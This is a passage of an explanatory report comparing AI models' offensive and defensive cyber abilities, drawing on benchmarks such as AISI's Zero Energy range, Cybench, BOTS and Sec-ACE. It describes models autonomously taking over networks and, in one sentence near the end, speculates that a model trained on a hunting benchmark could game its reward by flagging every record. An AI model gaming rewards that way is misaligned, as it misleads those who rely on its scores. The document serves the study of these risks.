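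A later ranking by the consulting firm Booz Allen shows how widely models can differ. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* gives scores of 80 for Claude Mythos, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Opus 4.8 is newer than either Opus model in Simbian's test. Simbian tested at least one Alibaba model but may not have tested Qwen3-Coder. A better harness would close some of the gap between the models.

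Kumar's claim is probably true of all 11 models if "most humans" means everyone. If it means people who work in security, Opus 4.6 may be better than most of them on some tasks, but there is little evidence that the other models are. In either case, Anthropic's evidence about Mythos Preview does not show whether the claim is true of models that were much weaker at attack.

### The hardened network of December 2026

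On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a route through The Last Ones for models to find but left none in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The models had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems without human help.

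| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still fail in others, but such a record would be unlikely if its true success rate were much below 78%.

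This is a large improvement in reliability since April, when the best model finished an easier network three times in ten. AISI has not quantified how much harder Zero Energy is. AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to challenge models for some time.

Some coverage made the result sound even faster. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the time of the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to comparing those five hours with AISI's five months of work, because that compares breaking into a network with building one and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

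#### What made the test easier

Zero Energy had software that automatically blocked some suspicious activity, but it still had no SOC, so nobody investigated alerts or tried to remove the intruder. AISI also turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

A configuration mistake gave the models another advantage by letting them reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they in effect started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can take over a network from the inside than of how well they can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

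The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. This may have helped or hindered the models, since a smaller network is easier to search but has fewer ways in.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but customers using the public versions would not get the same results. OpenAI gives approved security users a version that refuses less often.

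Other choices may have made the scores too low. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve them.

### Whether the claim holds for later models

"Better than most humans" understates how good GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are at attacking compared with people in general. They are probably also better than most people who work in security, at least on networks without active defenders. Many security jobs involve little hacking, and probably few security workers could take over a network like Zero Energy alone on every attempt. But this is a judgment based on how hard the task is, because neither Zorz nor Thesis9 reports any human attempts at it.

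The NCSC treats the change since April as a practical concern in its response to the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The result does not show that Kumar was right about the models he tested in April. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is newer than any of the seven known models in Simbian's test, and it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

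The newer models also have limits. Irregular tests models on real software and devices without planting any flaws in them. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software. But the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, "Elite". Those failures would mean the model is worse than the best human specialists only if the specialists could solve the same challenges.

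## Whether defense is harder than attack for AI

Ambuj Kumar says the models scored low because defense is harder than attack. He told MSSP Alert that an attacker has "a clear target", while a defender has only partial traces of the attacker. SecurityBrief quotes him describing defense as "reasoning across noisy, partial evidence rather than executing against a known target". For example, he says an LLM will find a flaw in an application but "may get confused" when asked to detect someone exploiting that flaw.

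The full argument is that an attacker knows what to attack and can tell when an attempt has worked, while a defender sees only some of the traces of an attack and doesn't know how many there are. The same model should therefore do worse at defense, and Kumar predicts that LLMs "will continue to be better at attacks, but not at defense". His published remarks don't include the point about knowing when an attempt has worked, which a British official made in September 2026. That point makes the argument much stronger.

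### Who has the clearer picture

An attacker who has just broken into a company's network often has to work out which computers matter and where the data is, while the company's own staff already know. The staff can also record more activity, or plant a fake password that no employee would use, so that anyone who tries it must be an intruder. On this view, the defender knows more than the attacker, and Simbian's agents lacked that advantage only because the test put them in networks they knew nothing about.

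The reply is that incomplete knowledge hurts an attacker less than a defender. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), the security company depthfirst's announcement of a flaw-finding benchmark, points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to secure every way in. If a network has ten ways in, an attacker who finds three can still get in, but a defender who finds three leaves seven open.

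Once the attacker is inside, however, the defender can have the advantage. Suppose the attacker needs ten steps to reach the data, and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. The defender will then notice at least one step 89% of the time, and one may be enough to start an investigation.

Simbian's scoring gives little credit for partial success because a model has to pass on every tactic, while an attack test usually gives full credit for any route that works. Some of the apparent gap between attack and defense therefore comes from this difference in scoring. Companies do have good reason to want completeness, though, since one overlooked account can let an intruder back in.

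### Knowing when something has worked

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar argument in a blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon wrote that attackers get a clear signal of success when an exploit works or a malicious program "calls home" by contacting the attacker's server, whereas defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state".

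An AI agent that can see it has failed can try something else. An empty search result doesn't show the agent that it has failed, which is why the ReAct agent in Tsegai and colleagues' study dismissed so many real attacks.

Some defensive tasks do have a clear signal of success, though. After fixing a flaw, a defender can rerun the old attack to see whether it still works. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), a Cisco benchmark, reports the results of such checks where an attack is available, and whether the repaired program passes its own tests. Attackers lack information too, since an intruder may not know that a security team is already watching.

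Given these objections, Chismon's point is weak for repairing software, but it remains strong for threat hunting, because no test can confirm that a hunter has found everything in a real network.

Chismon also argues that defenders have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a bad patch can take down the system that lets employees work from home. A person therefore has to approve each action and take responsibility for it. This is a strong reason for companies to hand defense over to AI slowly, but it can't explain Simbian's scores, because the agents only read logs and could not break anything.

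### The same models on both jobs

Kumar's claim is about the same model doing both attack and defense, but Simbian's benchmark tests only defense. A July 2026 study by Kassianik and colleagues tested both. They used the same kind of ReAct agent throughout and changed only its tools. Most runs had a spending limit of $2.10 per task.

The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from four hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent uses a command line and Python to find a hidden piece of text, and it gets up to three guesses. Each model tried every challenge three times, making 117 attempts per model.

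For defense, they used the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS v1), a contest from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. The agent investigates two incidents at a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises. One attacker defaced the company's website, and another infected a computer with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The 31 scored questions are worth 10,300 points. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer.

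| Model | Cybench: challenges solved | Cybench: attempts refused, out of 117 | BOTS v1: points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | 88.4% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher on attack and Opus 4.8 scored higher on defense. None of these models failed miserably at defense, although Kumar's theory would suggest they should have if it applied to every kind of defensive work.

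Opus 4.8's scores on the two tests do not show that it is better at defense than at attack, however, because the BOTS questions may be easier than the Cybench challenges. Comparing models on the same test is safer. GPT-5.5 beat an earlier run of Opus 4.8 on Cybench by 19.7 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9.4 to 30.8. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on BOTS by 12.8 points, but with only 31 questions, the plausible range is 0.9 to 27.4. Which model is better probably depends on whether the task is attack or defense, though the evidence is weaker for defense.

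#### Refusals

Some of the attack scores reflect refusals or blocked attempts more than ability. Fable 5 scored zero because its safeguards blocked every attempt before it used any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and succeeded on the other 11. Terra succeeded on 77 of the 78 it did not refuse.

Those near-perfect rates probably overstate the models' ability, since the challenges they refused may have been harder than the ones they accepted. A second set of runs gives a better estimate. Around July 20, the researchers' account passed an OpenAI identity check called Trusted Verification, and a few days later they retested the three GPT-5.6 models.

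| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | BOTS v1 before | BOTS v1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol scored 82 points higher on defense than on attack in one set of runs, but 8 points higher on attack in the other. Relying on only one set could therefore lead to a confident conclusion about Sol that the other contradicts.

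The fall in the defense scores is harder to explain. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the changes to verification alone, because the date and possibly OpenAI's own systems had also changed. All three models lost 12 to 14 points, about as much as the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This is another reason not to give that gap too much weight.

#### Answers without any logs

BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To check, the researchers asked the questions without giving the models any tools or access to the logs. In one version, the model saw only the question. In another, it also saw the official answers to any earlier questions that this one depended on.

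| Model | Question only | With earlier answers | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without seeing any log records. It may have remembered the answers or guessed some from clues in the questions. Either way, its 93.9% score does not measure only its ability to investigate.

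Fable 5 scored 14.6% from the question alone, so most of its 88.4% must have come from using the tools. Its result is therefore the better evidence that a model can investigate, even though its final score is lower. Fable 5 may also have guessed less often, in which case 14.6% understates how much it could have answered without the tools.

Subtracting one score from the other would not show a model's true skill, because Opus 4.8 might have found the same answers in the logs even if it had never seen them before. The researchers conclude that public tests like this one need such checks before anyone treats the scores as a measure of skill.

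They ran no equivalent check on Cybench. Its challenges also come from public competitions, so memory could have raised the attack scores as well.

#### What more money bought

Kassianik and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if they had stopped every task at 80 cents. The table shows the three models that had the full $2.10 limit on both tests. For Opus 4.8, it uses the earlier Cybench run, so that score differs slightly from the one above.

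| Model | Cybench: 80-cent limit | Cybench: full limit | BOTS v1: 80-cent limit | BOTS v1: full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Extra money helped Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash much more on attack than on defense. The researchers think this is because it pays for more attempts and more chances to recover from a false start in a hacking challenge, while in an investigation it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the important clue. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new Cybench challenges after 800 tool calls, while the best models on BOTS had earned nearly all their points within about 20 tool calls.

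This is the study's best support for the argument about clear signals. An agent that can see an exploit fail has a reason to keep trying, and eventually succeeds if it does.

GPT-5.5 did not follow this pattern and gained more on defense. Opus 4.8 also had little room to improve on BOTS, where it was missing only 8.7 points at the lower spending limit. With the extra money, it gained about 30% of those points, compared with 42% of the points it was missing on Cybench. The difference between attack and defense is much smaller when measured this way.

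#### How little this says about open hunting

BOTS is a guided investigation, so the agent always has a question to start from. The agent also finds out when an answer is wrong, which a real threat hunter usually doesn't.

For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent also received the answers to earlier ones. These answers seem to have helped, since they raised every model's score in the test without tools. But they do not fully explain the high scores, because Opus 4.8 earned 96.3% of the points on the eight questions without earlier answers and 93.4% on the rest. Those eight questions may have been easier.

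The study is therefore good evidence against the broad claim that LLMs fail at defense. It doesn't test whether a model would notice an intruder without being asked a question, know when to stop looking or find every malicious event, so Opus 4.8 could score 93.9% on BOTS and still do badly on Simbian's test. Kassianik and colleagues are careful about this, and present their conclusion about SOC work as a lesson in how to design tests.

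### Cisco's larger comparison

Sec-ACE, which Cisco released on December 2, 2026, also covers attack and defense in one framework. It is much larger, with 28 models and 1,294 tasks. Antipov reports that the tasks consist of 850 capture-the-flag challenges, 229 attacks on live vulnerable systems, 178 repairs of real flaws and 37 investigations with 325 questions. A ReAct agent both attacks and investigates, as in the Kassianik study.

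| Task | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Attacks on live vulnerable systems | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigations | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairing flaws | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

The best models answered only 64.3% of Sec-ACE's questions about threat hunting in Windows logs correctly. This is the Sec-ACE result closest to Simbian's test, and it fits Kumar's view that hunting is unusually hard for LLMs. But it is far above 4.49%, probably in large part because the agents had questions to answer and did not have to list every event.

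Refusals are an even bigger problem here than in the July study. Yang and Karbasi report that ten models have no attack scores, in eight cases because the provider refused attack tasks or does not offer them. Those ten include seven of the eight models with the best defense scores. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the benchmark, adds that the models with attack scores also refused some tasks on live systems, so those scores may be too low.

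One explanation for this leaderboard is that some of the companies with the strongest models also have the strictest safeguards. This is simpler than supposing that being good at attack makes a model bad at defense.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Kumar treats finding a flaw in an application as an attacker's skill. But a company that finds a flaw in its own software can fix it before anyone exploits it, and most people would call that defense. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists making systems harder to attack and detecting threats among the ways AI could help defenders.

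Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations, is the best-known example. Its roughly 50 members include Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic shared Mythos with defenders because of the same skill that made it dangerous. The security experts Bruce Schneier and David Lie write in their Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

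Companies also routinely use AI to find flaws in software. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes a system in which several specialized AI agents look for flaws in products such as Windows. Their findings go into the tools Microsoft's staff already use to rank problems and repair code.

If this counts as defense, models that are good at attack can also be very good at defense, and Kumar's claim holds only for detecting intruders. One can argue for his narrower meaning, since SOC staff spend their days on detection and response. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* argues that tests for defenders should cover the tasks that take up security teams' time, including investigation and threat hunting. But most readers will take a headline that AI "fails at defense" to mean much more than a failure to detect intruders.

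#### The cost of false alarms

In their essay, Schneier and Lie doubted how much Glasswing had proved. Anthropic reported that in 89% of 198 cases, human reviewers agreed with Mythos about how serious a flaw was. Schneier and Lie objected that nobody outside the company knew how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. Researchers studying similar models had found that those that caught nearly every real flaw also reported convincing but nonexistent flaws in code that was already fixed.

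False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are real. An attacker can try an automated attack on each and keep the first that works. A company that wants to fix all 100 may need staff to check all 1,000 reports.

The company can reduce that work by having the model build an attack for each flaw and test it on a copy of the program. This confirms many of the real flaws quickly. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the code is safe, so someone still has to decide what to do about the unconfirmed flaws.

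depthfirst found the same trade-off in August 2026, when it tested models on 910 known flaws in open-source software. Stronger models found more flaws but also raised more false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol kept going back to uncertain parts of the code and reported many problems that a human expert would not consider worth fixing. Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas, so it missed more but was right more often. When models thought for longer, they also became worse at recognizing that someone had already repaired a flaw. depthfirst sells a competing product, but the pattern is similar to what other tests found when models searched logs.

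Finding flaws for defense shares some of the difficulty of threat hunting. Defenders may use the same skill as attackers, but they have to meet a higher standard. They don't know how many flaws there are, and they have to find as many as possible without too many false alarms.

#### What fixing flaws leaves undone

Schneier and Lie also expected Mythos to do worse on software unlike the code it was trained on, such as medical devices and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness. Most owners of such software were not among the 50 organizations with access to Mythos.

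Attackers can also get in without exploiting a flaw. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Most used basic means, such as reusing passwords and other credentials left exposed. Companies still need people or software to detect such intrusions.

So far, AI models that find software flaws may be helping defenders more than attackers. By September, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, and Martin reports that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That could change, and some attacks go undetected for a long time.

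### Whether the gap will last

Whether Kumar's prediction holds depends on why the models did badly. Better models may also struggle if threat hunting is inherently hard, but more training could close much of the gap if the models have just been trained less on it.

Simbian's benchmark could provide that practice, since it runs in Gymnasium and a computer can check every answer. A developer could let a model attempt thousands of hunts and reward it for each correct flag. The simulator would not run out of problems quickly, because there are almost 5 million ways to choose four attack procedures from 106.

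Simbian seems to expect models to get better at defense. Its press release says that creating a benchmark is "often considered the first step towards enabling LLMs to solve that task". Kumar also told MSSP Alert that without aggressive investment in LLMs for defense, "we'd be toast", which suggests he thinks investment can help. His prediction is more plausible as a warning about what will happen if developers neglect defense.

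Cisco (2026) has already trained models on a similar search. It used reinforcement learning to train a family of small models, called Antares, to find the files in a program that contain a given type of weakness. A model can run up to 15 commands before submitting its list of files. On 500 tasks, the largest Antares model had an F1 score of 0.223 out of 1, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.229. GLM-5.2, which is about 250 times the size of that Antares model, scored 0.186. Running the tasks cost about $1 with Antares and $141 with GPT-5.5.

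That is impressive for such a small model, but 0.223 is still a low score. Training made the search much cheaper but not reliable. Cisco also kept the largest model private in case attackers misused it, which again shows how hard it is to separate defensive skills from offensive ones.

#### Why better scores might mislead

A model trained on Simbian's benchmark might learn to flag every record if wrong flags aren't penalized, or to find only what Sigma rules already catch. The five million campaigns contain only 106 procedures, so the model could also learn every procedure and still miss a new one.

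Developers could reduce these problems by writing new attacks, varying the networks and testing the model on procedures that weren't in its training, but someone would have to stage each attack and label its traces. Real companies can't supply complete labels because they don't know about every intruder in their own networks.

The best argument for Kumar's prediction is that attack is easier to practice, because any vulnerable program can serve as an exercise and the result is usually obvious. Models can therefore improve at defense while their attack skills improve faster. They have kept improving at attack. Kovacs reported that two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest network in December 2026.

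A permanent gap between attack and defense is most plausible in open hunting through real networks, where a model can't check whether it found everything. It is less likely in investigating known incidents, which models already do well, or in repairing flaws, which has signals clear enough to train on. A fair test would give fresh hunts and attacks to each new generation of models and to skilled people, then measure whether the models gain on the people faster at attack than at hunting.

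Defenders may also be slower than attackers to use AI, even after any gap in ability closes, because attackers don't have the same reason to wait until mistakes are easy to reverse. Chismon advises organizations to start with low-risk jobs, such as summarizing threat reports, and to judge riskier ones partly by how easily someone could reverse a mistake.
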